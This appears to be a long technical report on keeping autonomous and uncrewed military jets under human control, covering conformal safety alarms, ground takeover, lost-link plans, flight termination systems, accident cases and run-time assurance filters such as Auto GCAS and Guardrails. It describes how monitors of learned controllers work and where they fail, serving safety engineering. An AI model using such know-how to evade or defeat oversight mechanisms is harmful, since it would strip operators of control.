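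Even a good outlier score would miss some faults. If a sensor freezes at a believable value, the controller receives a false input that resembles its training data. In the example of the mistaken chase aircraft, the inputs might also look normal, because the controller is intercepting an aircraft just as it did in training. These scores therefore can't replace the independent measurements described earlier.

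### An alarm calibrated on simulated flights

Another approach is to estimate whether the aircraft's motion is about to become unsafe, without examining the software's internal activity. Feldman, Harp and colleagues designed an alarm of this kind in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (November 2025). They intended it for test pilots, but a control room could display the same warning. "Conformal" refers to conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting an alarm threshold from past cases.

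In their example, the pilot pushes the rudder one way and then the other, for a second each. The flight counts as unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g. The team doesn't know exactly how the new aircraft will respond, so it simulates many versions with slightly different characteristics and collects 50 unsafe flights, plus the safe ones that occur along the way.

The alarm then works as follows:

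1. Every 0.05 seconds, it takes the latest three sets of readings. Each set contains the sideslip angle, roll rate, yaw rate, sideways acceleration, and the positions of the ailerons and rudder.
2. A simple linear formula uses these 18 numbers to predict all six readings 0.25 seconds ahead.
3. The alarm compares the prediction with the simulated cases. It finds the nearest unsafe case and the nearest safe one, and calculates a score.
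4. If the score is at or below a threshold, it tells the pilot to abort.

The score is:

score = (distance to nearest unsafe case)² − (distance to nearest safe case)²

A low score means the predicted state looks more like the unsafe cases. For example, if the nearest unsafe case is 0.2 away and the nearest safe one is 0.3 away, the score is 0.2² − 0.3² = 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05.

To set the threshold, the team chooses an acceptable miss rate, which is the share of unsafe flights that would get no warning at least 0.25 seconds ahead. It then scores each of the 50 unsafe cases as if it were new, comparing it with the other 49 and with the safe cases, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The position of the threshold in this list is:

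position = (number of unsafe cases + 1) × (1 − miss rate), rounded up

For 50 cases and a miss rate of 10 percent, this is 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, so the threshold is the 46th score. If a new unsafe flight comes from the same source as the other 50, its score is equally likely to fall in any of 51 places in the order. The chance that its score is no higher than the 46th is therefore at least 46 in 51, so the chance of a miss is at most 5 in 51, or 9.8 percent.

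The formula also gives the number of unsafe cases a stricter alarm needs. For a miss rate of 1 percent, the position would be 51, but the list has only 50 scores. The team would need at least 99 unsafe cases for that rate and at least 999 for 0.1 percent. It can easily simulate that many, but it cannot crash or overload that many real aircraft, so a strict guarantee has to rely on simulation.

An alarm that sounds on nearly every flight would miss very few unsafe ones, so Feldman and colleagues also measured how often safe flights passed without an alarm. They built the alarm from 10 separate sets of simulated flights and tested it on 500 more. It kept misses within the chosen rate and distinguished safe from unsafe flights better than an alarm based on the current sideways acceleration.

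A simpler rule did better still. It used the same prediction formula but sounded the alarm only when the predicted sideways acceleration came too close to the limit. According to the paper, this rule needs a limit that can be written down and calculated in flight, whereas the paper's own method could also learn from cases that experts had only labelled unsafe. For the many limits that are already simple numbers, though, a control room would do well to start by displaying the predicted value beside the current one.

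All these results come from simulations that use a linear model of one manoeuvre. The guarantee also assumes that the real aircraft behaves like one picked at random from the simulated ones. If it has a loose control surface or an aerodynamic effect that the simulation left out, the real miss rate could be much higher than 10 percent, and the alarm would give no sign of it. The team should compare the predictions with the readings that arrive 0.25 seconds later, and stop trusting the alarm if the errors grow.

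The method would be even harder to apply to a learned controller. The rudder manoeuvre follows a fixed sequence, which makes the next quarter of a second fairly predictable, but an agent in a dogfight can reverse a turn in that time. The simulated cases would have to include the agent, and each retrained version would need a new set, because different software leads the aircraft into different situations. The quarter-second warning is also only a sixth of the 1.5 seconds the earlier examples allowed for a response from the ground.

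## Taking control or ending the flight from the ground

People on the ground can send an uncrewed jet orders ranging from flying to a new waypoint to destroying itself. The milder orders tend to need more working equipment on the aircraft, so the fault that makes a team want to intervene may already have made the mildest ones impossible.

| Intervention | What must still work on the aircraft |
|---|---|
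| New mission order | Command link, mission autonomy, navigation, flight control system |
| Disengaging mission autonomy | Command link, the switch between the software layers, flight control system, a simple mode to take over |
| Manual remote control | Command link with a short delay, flight control system, a hand-flying mode, live attitude and speed data |
| Planned return or orbit | Flight control system, navigation, a stored route, enough fuel; the command link only if the operator starts it |
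| Engine cut | A receiver and the fuel shut-off; flight controls too, if the glide path matters |
| Destruction or a forced dive | Termination receiver, its power supply, and the charges or control surfaces it acts on |

### New orders and switching the autonomy off

General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* reports that the team switched on mission autonomy from the ground station console during the YFQ-42A's four-hour flight in February 2026. Taylor's *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software* describes the operator's subsequent orders as mission-level commands. The jet had first flown without this software, so it had an older way of flying to fall back on.

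Cutting the autonomy software's output leaves the flight control system without a target, so switching autonomy off safely also means supplying a new one. Suppose the software has the jet banked at 80 degrees when the operator disengages it. A fallback mode that held the bank and the height would have to pull 1 ÷ cos 80°, or about 5.8 g. Rolling level and then holding height is much safer, but it still needs room below the jet if the nose is down. The team should test disengagement from the steepest attitudes the software can reach, starting at a safe height.

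The F-22 pilot who directed a YFQ-44A in October 2026 could send new orders, the mildest intervention in the table. Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* notes that the Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres, the simulated combat tasks or details of the software. An exercise announced in February 2026 gives a better idea of such orders. According to Air Force Times' *F-22 Raptor, MQ-20 drone complete manned-unmanned flight exercise* (2026), an F-22 pilot used a tactical data link to command an MQ-20, an older General Atomics drone, which flew to waypoints, held patrol patterns and carried out simulated attacks.

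When a fighter pilot directs an unmanned jet in flight, the pilot and someone on the ground may both be sending it orders. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, lists the 412th Test Wing among the units that took part, so test staff were presumably watching from the ground, but the public accounts don't identify who could have taken back control of the jet. The team needs a rule for conflicting orders before such a flight. A stop command from the ground should override any task from the fighter, and the fighter pilot needs to know about it at once.

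U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes checks made before an irreversible step, a YFQ-44A firing an AIM-120 missile at a simulated target in July 2026. The Air Force evaluated the data link between the jet and the weapon, testing in a simulated environment whether the jet carried out operator commands precisely. Stop orders deserve the same testing, and in flight as well, because people use them so rarely that a fault could go unnoticed for months.

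### Flying by hand

Manual control places the greatest demands on the radio link. The operator sees the nose drop, pulls back, and waits for telemetry to show the result. If the round trip takes half a second, the operator may pull again before the first correction appears on the screen and then have to push forward to undo both. The operator's corrections can build into an oscillation. An aircraft is easier to fly over a slow link if its flight control system accepts a desired bank angle or climb rate rather than raw stick movements.

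A takeover can work well when the pilot is close. KentOnline reports that a Tekever AR5 drone lost power in both engines while landing at Lydd, in southern England. A pilot by the runway noticed he could not hear the engines, took control and landed the drone safely. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) still classed the event as serious. The pilot was close enough to notice the silence and was already waiting to fly the aircraft, neither of which is true of the operator of a distant jet.

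### When the command link fails

An aircraft that has lost its command link can only follow decisions that people made before take-off. They have to choose how long it waits, where it goes and when it gives up. A plan for a jet flying at 200 metres per second might look like this (the numbers are invented):

1. For the first 5 seconds, the jet continues what it was doing.
2. It then disengages mission autonomy, levels its wings and climbs to an agreed height.
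3. It flies to an agreed point and orbits there for up to 10 minutes while the operator tries to restore the link.
4. If the link stays down, it follows a stored route home and lands itself.
5. If it can't reach the runway with the fuel left, it flies to an empty site and ends the flight there.

The first delay is a compromise. In 5 seconds the jet covers a kilometre, possibly while manoeuvring near another aircraft. But with a half-second delay, any turn that hid an antenna could end the test point. The team can set the delay by measuring how long ordinary dropouts last on early flights, and shorten it for test points that bring two aircraft close together.

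Climbing helps restore contact. By the radio-horizon formula given earlier, a climb from 500 to 3,000 metres extends radio range over flat ground from about 92 to 225 kilometres. The test range has to keep that height clear of other traffic, including the chase aircraft. This is also a good reason to use a fixed route rather than let the autonomy software choose one, since controllers can clear the way for an aircraft that is out of contact only if they know where it will go.

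Fuel limits how long the jet can orbit. If it has 30 minutes of fuel, needs 12 to get home and must keep 8 in reserve, it has to leave within 10 minutes. Headwinds and damage shorten that limit, so the jet should recalculate it during the flight. The plan must also cover what the jet does when the link returns. The jet should stay on its lost-link route until the operator sends a new order, because resuming the old task could send it into airspace that the range has since given to someone else.

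Taking control or ending a flight from the ground depends on a working aircraft. In August 2011, a controller in California lost every data link with an EQ-4B, a communications-relay version of the Global Hawk drone, over Afghanistan. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Questions Remain over Cause of Global Hawk Crash* reports that radar showed the drone kept flying until it lost control in ordinary turbulence and fell from 51,000 feet. The controller followed the correct procedures, and investigators could not find a clear cause.

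The lost-link routine failed on a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, during a test flight from Patuxent River, Maryland, on 2 August 2010. Operators lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off, according to the Navy's account in FlightGlobal. AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* quotes a Navy commander as saying that a stored program should then have brought the helicopter straight back to land. Instead, it flew 23 miles north-northwest, into the restricted airspace around Washington, DC. A Navy spokesman told CBS News that it was about 40 miles from the city.

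The operators regained control by moving to another ground control station. That took about 30 minutes, according to IEEE Spectrum, and the military nearly sent fighters after the helicopter. The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" and restricted Fire Scout flights. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that a user's action contributed to the error.

A second station could command the Fire Scout, so the helicopter's receiver was evidently still usable. The spare station was therefore more useful than the automatic return, and any team flying an uncrewed aircraft should have one ready, with its own transmitter. The Fire Scout was also slow enough to leave time to switch stations, whereas a jet at 450 knots would cover 225 nautical miles in 30 minutes.

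A team can test lost-link logic by switching off the command transmitter while a second one is on standby. One successful return from straight and level flight is fairly weak evidence that the logic works, because the software may behave differently during a turn, on approach, after an operator has partly entered a command, or while it is handling another fault. The team can simulate many of these combinations, then fly the ones that look most likely to cause trouble.

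### Flight termination systems

A flight termination system is meant to work when everything else on the aircraft has failed. The range safety officer's switch sends a coded signal from a ground transmitter to a dedicated receiver on the aircraft, which checks the code and triggers termination. The receiver should have its own antenna and battery, so that an electrical failure that disables the autopilot doesn't also disable the termination system.

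US flight termination systems usually operate between 420 and 450 MHz. The simplest command code is a set sequence of three audio tones, while a more elaborate one uses a pattern of eleven characters, each made of tones. Operators send an "arm" command before the "destruct" command, so a single error is less likely to end the flight. On a rocket, explosive charges then rupture the propellant tanks and the engines shut down (NASA, 2023). On an aircraft, the system may stop the engine and move the control surfaces to force a steep spiral.

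Fitting a separate switch achieves little if nobody has shown that it works. The AAIB's *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* describes a demonstration at Goodwood in southern England in July 2019, when a pilot lost control of a 95-kilogram electric aircraft. He operated the safety "kill switch", but it had no effect. The aircraft climbed to about 8,000 feet, entering airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick Airport, and came down about 40 metres from occupied houses when its battery ran out.

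US ranges ask for strong evidence on this point. Agte and colleagues cite the Range Commanders Council's standard 319, which requires termination components to have a reliability of 0.999 with 95 percent confidence. To demonstrate that by testing alone, a team would need enough successes in a row that a system just short of the standard would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing them all:

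0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 2,995

Running 2,995 tests without a failure is impractical on a complete system when each test destroys something. Redundancy makes the target easier to approach. If two channels each work 97 percent of the time and fail independently, both fail in 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.09 percent, of cases. Demonstrating 97 percent reliability at the same confidence takes 99 tests per channel without a failure. However, a shared battery or coding error could make both channels fail together, and the calculation would no longer hold.

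A termination system also needs a rule for losing the ground signal. Early systems monitored a continuous tone from the ground, and losing it for longer than a set time could end the flight. Agte and colleagues found no universal value for that time, which each range and equipment maker specifies. Ending the flight when the tone is lost protects the public if a jet flies out of the transmitter's reach, but it can also destroy a healthy jet that has only flown behind a mountain. Alternatively, the system can do nothing until it receives a command, but then the range must be sure that the signal reaches every part of the flight area.

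### Drawing the line

The range safety officer can't wait until an errant jet reaches a town, because it will keep moving after the command. The range therefore draws a termination line some distance short of anything it has to protect:

distance = speed × delay + distance travelled while falling + position error

Suppose the jet is flying at 200 metres per second at a height of 6,000 metres, and the termination action happens 3 seconds after it crosses the line. The jet covers 600 metres in that time. If it then falls freely, it takes about 35 seconds to reach the ground and travels up to 7 kilometres forwards, ignoring wind and air resistance. Adding 100 metres for position error, the line should be about 7.7 kilometres from the town.

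The termination action affects how far the aircraft travels much more than the delay before it does. If termination only stops the engine, a jet that glides ten metres forwards for every metre of height it loses could travel 60 kilometres from a height of 6 kilometres. A termination system may therefore deliberately make an aircraft unflyable. A parachute also shortens the forward distance, but the wind can carry the aircraft sideways. A 10-metre-per-second wind moves it 6 kilometres during a ten-minute descent.

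The line also has to allow for the manoeuvres a jet might make next. A rocket's path bends slowly, so range staff can continuously calculate where it would land if its engines stopped at that moment. A jet can reverse its heading in well under a minute, so a line that looks distant while the jet flies away from it may be close once the jet has turned. Teams testing mission autonomy should assume the sharpest turn that the flight control system allows, regardless of the planned route on the test card.

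### Interventions that destroyed the aircraft

On 29 March 1999, a Global Hawk with nothing wrong with it crashed because its flight termination system was activated by mistake. The large surveillance drone, worth $45 million, was on a test flight from Edwards through the neighbouring range at China Lake. NASA's *Inadvertent activation of a flight termination system* (1999) records that the drone received the arm and destruct commands from a range that wasn't involved in the flight. The termination system worked as designed, and the drone shut down its engine, rolled onto its back and dived into the desert, surprising the pilot of its F-16 chase aircraft, according to Time's *The Pentagon Capers*. It crashed inside restricted airspace and injured nobody.

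Flight International reported that the Air Force investigation traced the signal to Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, where a transmitter was being tested for Global Hawk flights planned for the following month. No termination transmitter was operating at Edwards. The rules required teams to coordinate frequencies only within one training area, and Edwards and Nellis were in separate areas.

The aircraft was high enough to receive the signal from across that boundary. Norris puts it more than 250 kilometres from the transmitter, and Aviation Week's *Faulty signal caused Global Hawk crash* gives its altitude as 41,000 feet. The radio horizon from that height is about 460 kilometres over flat ground. At 250 kilometres, an aircraft below about 12,000 feet would probably never have received the signal. A team that flies a high-altitude jet should therefore coordinate its termination frequency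 with every transmitter inside the aircraft's radio horizon, regardless of range boundaries.

In November 2001, another accidental command ended the flight of an Army missile about 55 seconds after launch, as NASA's *Inadvertent Activation of a Flight Termination System on an Army Owned Missile* (2001) describes. The two losses led to work on encrypted commands. *Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)* describes the older codes as secure but not encrypted, and reports a flight demonstration of the new system.

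Encryption only blocks commands from senders who lack the key. The team at Nellis was testing the termination command for the same type of aircraft, and if both teams had loaded the same key, the Global Hawk would still have accepted an encrypted command. Each aircraft needs its own key for each mission, and anyone testing a transmitter on the ground should use a key that no airborne aircraft has.

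A person can also end a flight by misreading what the automation is doing. On 13 June 2018, WK050, one of the British Army's Watchkeeper drones, was landing at Aberporth in Wales. The Ministry of Defence (2019) later released its investigation report, with redactions, under freedom-of-information law. Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals* sets out the sequence:

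1. The drone touched down beyond its planned point, and its computer failed to register that it had landed.
2. Near the end of the runway, the system aborted the landing automatically. The engine powered up and the drone climbed away.
3. At a height of 12 metres, the pilot cut the engine.
4. The drone glided over a road and hit a tree 900 metres beyond the intended landing point, near a school.

The investigators concluded that the drone "would have completed its automatic go-around" and could then have tried to land again. Forces News says this would have happened if the crew *had* taken control, but the crew did intervene, so the sentence must mean if they had not.

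A sensing fault had created a recoverable situation, and the engine cut therefore turned it into a crash. The decision is understandable, because a drone that has just landed and suddenly accelerates towards the end of the runway looks out of control, and the pilot has only a few seconds to decide. A large "automatic go-around" message on the operator's screen would help, as would a briefed minimum height below which nobody cuts the engine of an aircraft that is climbing normally.

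Crews had damaged Watchkeepers before by overriding the same kind of protection. The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016) describes the loss of WK006. Its crew used an override that switched off the automatic landing abort, and the aircraft hit the runway at Boscombe Down at a 35-degree nose-down angle. WK031 crashed in very similar circumstances in 2014, when its crew wanted to be sure of landing before a storm. Operators should be able to see exactly which protections an override removes.

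In 2020, a police-type drone fell about 70 feet into a pond in Crawley after its pilot stopped the motors by mistake. The AAIB (2021) reported that he didn't recognise the emergency cut-out icon that had appeared on his screen and activated it while trying to clear it. Requiring two separate actions, such as lifting a cover and then pressing a button, would prevent most errors of this kind. This would take perhaps a second, which a team can add to the delay in the termination-line formula.

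### Moving the termination decision aboard

Rocket ranges increasingly rely on onboard systems to terminate flights, rather than on a person sending a radio command. Mobility Engineering Technology's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable* explains that a range officer may have only 2.5 seconds to interpret the data and decide, excluding the time needed to send the command. An officer under that pressure can easily destroy a good rocket. An onboard unit can apply the same rules within a fraction of a second and doesn't need to be in sight of a ground station.

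NASA flew test hardware for an autonomous flight termination unit on a sounding rocket in April 2006. The first operational use came on 19 February 2017, on a SpaceX Falcon 9. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SpaceX Launch Pioneered Autonomous Termination System*, the head of Air Force Space Command said the change would allow ranges to use fewer radars and less telemetry. It also removes the need for command transmitters along the flight path. This ground equipment is expensive to run, and Agte and colleagues report that a Space Force colonel complained that animals digging and chewing near the radars could cause trouble. Federal launch ranges were due to require onboard units for every launch by 2025.

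The unit compares the vehicle's position with rules that the range approved before the flight. Agte, Santos and Marzolf (2026), in *Building Trust in Autonomous Systems through an Alternative Test Strategy*, describe three of them in a unit that runs the US Space Force's safety software:

- If the vehicle crosses a flight boundary, the unit ends the flight.
- If the unit loses GPS for too long, it ends the flight.
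- If the vehicle crosses a "gate", a line at a set place on its route, the unit disables its own ability to end the flight.

The gate exists because terminating a flight can become more dangerous than letting it continue. For example, once a rocket has almost reached orbit, breaking it up no longer protects anyone near the launch site.

To follow these rules reliably, the unit needs several GPS receivers, and inertial sensors that can track its motion through a short GPS outage. It also has at least two processors that check each other and two separate circuits to trigger the charges. Engineers add logic that arms the unit only during certain phases of flight. They also protect the boundary file with a digital signature, which proves that nobody has altered the file since its approval. If the approved file contains a misplaced corner, the unit will still enforce the wrong boundary.

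An onboard decision to end a flight doesn't guarantee that it ends promptly either. On the first full flight of SpaceX's Starship, in April 2023, the onboard system fired its charges after the rocket had lost control, but the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up. A vehicle moving at 500 metres per second covers 20 kilometres in that time. A range therefore also needs evidence that the charges will rupture the tanks promptly once fired.

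Agte and colleagues tested an onboard unit on a crewed NASA aircraft at Edwards on 13 September 2025. The pilots deliberately flew across virtual boundaries. The unit issued a termination command after each type of breach the team had programmed and when the team simulated a loss of GPS, and it disabled itself at a gate. Nothing on the aircraft acted on the commands. The test was sensible and cost less than half as much as a conventional one, but the team doesn't report the number of crossings or how quickly the unit responded. Agte and colleagues also want missile programmes to adopt the technology.

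Uncrewed jets are a harder case than rockets. They loiter, turn back and may fly for hours, so they spend far more time near a boundary. A team may also want to jam GPS deliberately to test the mission autonomy. A unit that ends the flight after prolonged GPS loss could then destroy the jet in the middle of a successful test. The range could allow a longer outage if the unit's inertial sensors are accurate enough, and move the boundary inwards to cover the growing position error.

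The unit must also navigate independently of the software under test. On 11 December 2025, an experimental drone over Salisbury Plain in England flew through its geofence, the virtual boundary stored in its software. AAIB's *Experimental Drone Variant 4J* (2026) explains that the navigation module under test was faulty. The same module was supposed to switch to GPS or another source if its own navigation failed, so one fault left the drone without its position or a working backup.

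The operator of that flight first tried to recover the navigation, then confirmed that the drone had not strayed over a populated area, and only then ended the flight by sending it into a vertical descent. An onboard unit with its own GPS would have acted sooner, at the boundary, but it would not have checked whether anyone was underneath. The range would therefore have had to make sure beforehand that the ground along the whole boundary was clear.

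## Safety limits built into the aircraft

An onboard termination unit protects people on the ground by sacrificing the aircraft, whereas most other onboard safety limits are designed to save it. The simplest kind disconnects the experimental software and leaves it off. Subtler ones take over for a few seconds or blend their own commands with those of whoever is flying. All of these have flown on F-16s, so they can be judged on flight experience.

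### Safety trips on the X-62A

The X-62A's safety trips were proven in the late 1990s, long before the aircraft carried a learned controller. The Air Current reports that the trips monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the trip disengages the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and transfers control to the safety pilot. The Air Force upgraded the aircraft's computers in 2022 but did not change the trips. Calspan, a company that supports the aircraft, calls the X-62A's unmodified safety systems an "ultimate risk mitigator" for testing AI.

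*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) lists values that such trips can monitor, including airspeed, load, roll rate, sideslip, the angle at which the wing meets the air, and the position and speed of each control surface. The paper examines the hazards of a proposed test in which a neural network would fly the X-62A, or a similarly equipped Learjet, into formation with another aircraft.

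Together, the limits keep the aircraft within a smaller range of flight than an ordinary F-16 can handle, which leaves the safety pilot some room to recover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the airframe can take 9 g, the trip acts at 7 g, and the software pulls so abruptly that the load rises by 6 g per second. The trip then has a third of a second to stop the rise before the load reaches 9 g, which is less time than an engineer on the ground needs to notice it.

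Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that after a trip the aircraft still seems to be getting worse at first, then slowly improves. Engineers watching telemetry would see the same thing. Unless their displays show that a trip has occurred, someone may call for a second recovery while the first is still working.

Gray also said that every AI test on the aircraft had counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying, and he credited the trips with much of this. But the trips mostly monitor the aircraft's own motion, so a jet flying smoothly towards a mountain or another aircraft might not trigger them. In the test that Hobbs and colleagues analysed, separate software would handle collisions and airspace boundaries, with the safety pilot as a backup. The low-risk rating therefore depends on the pilot as well as the trips, and it wouldn't automatically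 apply to an uncrewed jet with identical trips.

### When nobody is aboard to take over

After a trip, the safety pilot first flies the aircraft and then decides what to do next. A remote operator can make that decision but is usually too far away to take over the flying immediately. For example, a jet in a 30-degree dive at 200 metres per second loses 100 metres of height every second. If a trip occurs during the dive, the radio link takes half a second, and the operator needs 4 seconds to work out which way up the jet is, the jet falls 450 metres before the first correction arrives. A simple onboard recovery mode could start to roll level and pull up within a tenth of a second, after the jet has fallen 10 metres.

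On an uncrewed jet, a safety trip should therefore hand control to a recovery mode that levels the wings, climbs and orbits. The operator can then check the telemetry and decide whether to bring the jet home or switch the software back on. The jet shouldn't switch it back on by itself, because a persistent fault could cause repeated trips. Hobbs and colleagues call a design "latched" if it keeps the backup in command until set conditions are met. After a trip, a sensible condition is a new order from the ground. If the command link has failed too, the jet should proceed to its lost-link routine.

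The recovery mode also has to be more trustworthy than the software it replaces. The X-62A goes back to flying like an F-16, a type with decades of service. On a new jet, the flight control system is also a prototype, and disconnecting the mission autonomy does not fix a fault in the autopilot, such as the one on a YFQ-42A.

A team could practise this kind of handover on the X-62A, whose control system permits remote control from the ground, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *X-62 Variable-Stability In-Flight Test Aircraft*. A recovery mode and a remote operator could handle the recovery, with the safety pilot taking the controls only if they failed.

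### Recovering at the last safe moment

Run-time assurance doesn't have to end the test. In a switching design, the monitor replaces the controller's commands with a planned manoeuvre, then gives control back once the danger has passed. The best-known example is the automatic ground collision avoidance system, or Auto GCAS, which the Air Force began fitting to F-16s in September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes how it works:

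1. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of terrain heights.
2. In flight, the system uses GPS and inertial navigation to find the aircraft's place on the map. It scans the ground ahead and builds a profile of the highest points.
3. It continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery started now.
4. If that path would hit the profile, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.
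5. It then returns control to the pilot.

The method works because of its third step, in which the system checks whether a recovery would still succeed given the aircraft's dive as well as its height. The table shows this for a jet flying at 250 metres per second over flat ground. It assumes the jet takes a second to roll level and then pulls up at 5 g, about 1 g of which only offsets gravity.

| Dive angle | Rate of descent | Height the recovery uses | Height at which it starts, with half a second to spare |
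|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 43 m/s | 70 m | 90 m |
| 30° | 125 m/s | 340 m | 400 m |
| 60° | 217 m/s | 1,010 m | 1,120 m |

A system that used one fixed height for every dive would have to act at 1,120 metres to be safe in a 60-degree dive, so it would interrupt a pilot in a 10-degree dive who still had 24 seconds to spare. The F-22 programme nevertheless chose a preset height without a terrain scan. This design is simpler and needs no map, but the preset height has to be safe over the highest ground in the area.

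The designers of Auto GCAS wanted to keep it from intervening too early, which had been a problem with previous systems. The F-16 had already received six warning systems, and its accident rate hadn't changed. Warnings couldn't help an unconscious pilot, and conscious pilots found the early alarms so annoying that they ignored them or switched them off. The designers had pilots dive at the ground from many angles and found that the pilots didn't like to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. They therefore set the system to act when only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remained, by which point an alert pilot will normally have pulled up.

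A learned controller lacks a pilot's discomfort with flying close to the ground. If its training rewarded low flying, it might regularly come within a second of the last safe moment to pull up, and the ground-collision avoidance system would then intervene repeatedly even though nothing had failed. For an uncrewed jet, the team should measure how close its own software normally gets to that moment and set the system's activation time accordingly.

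### Aircraft saved and aircraft lost

Auto GCAS has the strongest record of any onboard limit discussed here. Air Combat Command says the system's development tests covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports that the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli business credits it with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s in service. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an earlier count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will also adopt the system.

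Counting saves requires a judgement about what would have happened without the system. This is fairly easy for two cases described in Popular Science, in which pilots lost consciousness under high g over Nevada. The system took over at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and 4,000 feet in the other, and both pilots woke up during the pull-up and helped to finish it. Other cases are less clear. The EurAsian Times reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts three F-22 recoveries as saves, while Lockheed Martin counts only one, apparently because of changes in the available data and differences between software versions.

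AFRL also claims that the system can prevent 98 percent of the F-16 deaths in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. This figure describes the system's capability. Its success rate in service would be the number of saves divided by the number of times an aircraft fitted with the system needed saving, but the published tallies include only the saves.

An F-16 fitted with Auto GCAS crashed after taking off from Osan Air Base in South Korea in May 2023. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024) summarises the accident board's findings. Eleven seconds after take-off, the jet suffered a partial electrical failure. In less than 30 seconds it lost its inertial navigation, Auto GCAS and all outside communication. The main horizon display was wrong, the backup disagreed with it, and neither showed a warning. The pilot was in cloud and couldn't tell which way was up. He came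 out of the cloud too low and too steep to recover, and ejected at 710 feet.

The electrical fault that disoriented the pilot also disabled Auto GCAS, which is designed to rescue disoriented pilots. The radio had failed too, so nobody on the ground could have talked him through the emergency. For an autonomous jet, a team should trace the power supply and navigation data of each onboard safety limit to their sources, to check that the limit shares neither with the software it constrains.

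The F-16V that Taiwan's air force lost at sea on 6 January 2026 did not have Auto GCAS. The air force's older F-16s have partly analogue flight controls, which makes the system difficult to install, and the defence minister hoped to finish the installation by the end of 2027. In NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), a former F-16 instructor cautions against blaming the crash on the missing system. Auto GCAS depends on data from the mission computer, so it could not have acted if that computer had failed.

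The same article describes a narrower escape on 8 December 2025, when another Taiwanese F-16V pilot passed out in a hard manoeuvre. The jet fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet before repeated radio calls from the pilot of an accompanying aircraft woke him. Human oversight saved the aircraft, but it was slow and depended on a working radio, an attentive colleague and a pilot who could be woken.

### Blending commands with Guardrails

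Filtering designs change the controller's commands only as much as safety requires, which avoids losing test points to sudden takeovers. Guardrails, the filter that Singletary and colleagues flew on the X-62A, makes these changes by mixing two sets of commands.

First, Guardrails checks whether the aircraft is in a safe state by simulating a backup manoeuvre from its present state. The state belongs to the safe set if the aircraft would stay within every limit throughout the manoeuvre and end in a condition from which it could continue safely. The simulation is needed because an aircraft can be within every limit but unable to avoid breaking one, such as a jet 500 metres from an airspace boundary and heading straight for it at 200 metres per second. The smallest margin in the simulation shows how close the aircraft is to the edge of the safe set.

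Guardrails then uses this margin to set a blending factor, λ (lambda), between 0 and 1:

command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ = e^(−β × margin)

If the margin is zero or negative, λ is 1 and the aircraft follows only the backup manoeuvre. The designer chooses β, which determines how sharply control shifts to the backup as the margin approaches zero.

Suppose the margin is in seconds and β is 0.5. The pilot asks for a roll of 40 degrees per second towards a boundary, while the backup manoeuvre calls for 20 degrees per second away from it. (The numbers are invented.)

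| Margin | λ | Roll command sent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 0.01 | 40°/s towards the boundary |
| 4 s | 0.14 | 32°/s towards it |
| 2 s | 0.37 | 18°/s towards it |
| 1 s | 0.61 | 4°/s towards it |
| 0 s | 1.00 | 20°/s away from it |

At a margin of about 0.8 seconds, the two commands cancel out. A pilot who keeps pushing towards the limit can therefore fly just inside it, which a switching design would not allow. Guardrails also needs fairly little computing. It only has to simulate one manoeuvre and calculate a weighted average, while many other filters solve an optimisation problem at every step to find the safe command closest to the original one.

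### How early the backup turn must start

The backup manoeuvre in the X-62A tests was a 180-degree turn at constant height, in whichever direction was shorter. The load in a level turn is 1 ÷ cos(bank angle), as in the earlier 80-degree example, and the radius is:

radius = speed² ÷ (9.81 × tan(bank angle))

At 200 metres per second and 60 degrees of bank, the load is 2 g and the turn radius is 40,000 ÷ (9.81 × 1.73), or about 2.4 kilometres. A jet flying straight at a boundary moves one full radius closer before its turn brings it parallel to the boundary.

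| Bank angle | Load | Radius at 200 m/s | Time to turn parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 1.4 g | 4.1 km | 32 s |
| 60° | 2.0 g | 2.4 km | 18 s |
| 75° | 3.9 g | 1.1 km | 9 s |

The filter has to start farther from the boundary than the turn radius. If the jet takes 2 seconds to roll into the turn, it can cover up to 400 metres more. The simplified aircraft model in Guardrails ignores wind, and a wind of 20 metres per second towards the boundary would add another 370 metres during the turn at 60 degrees of bank. The team should therefore plan for the filter to start about 3.1 kilometres from the boundary, or nearly 16 seconds of straight flight.

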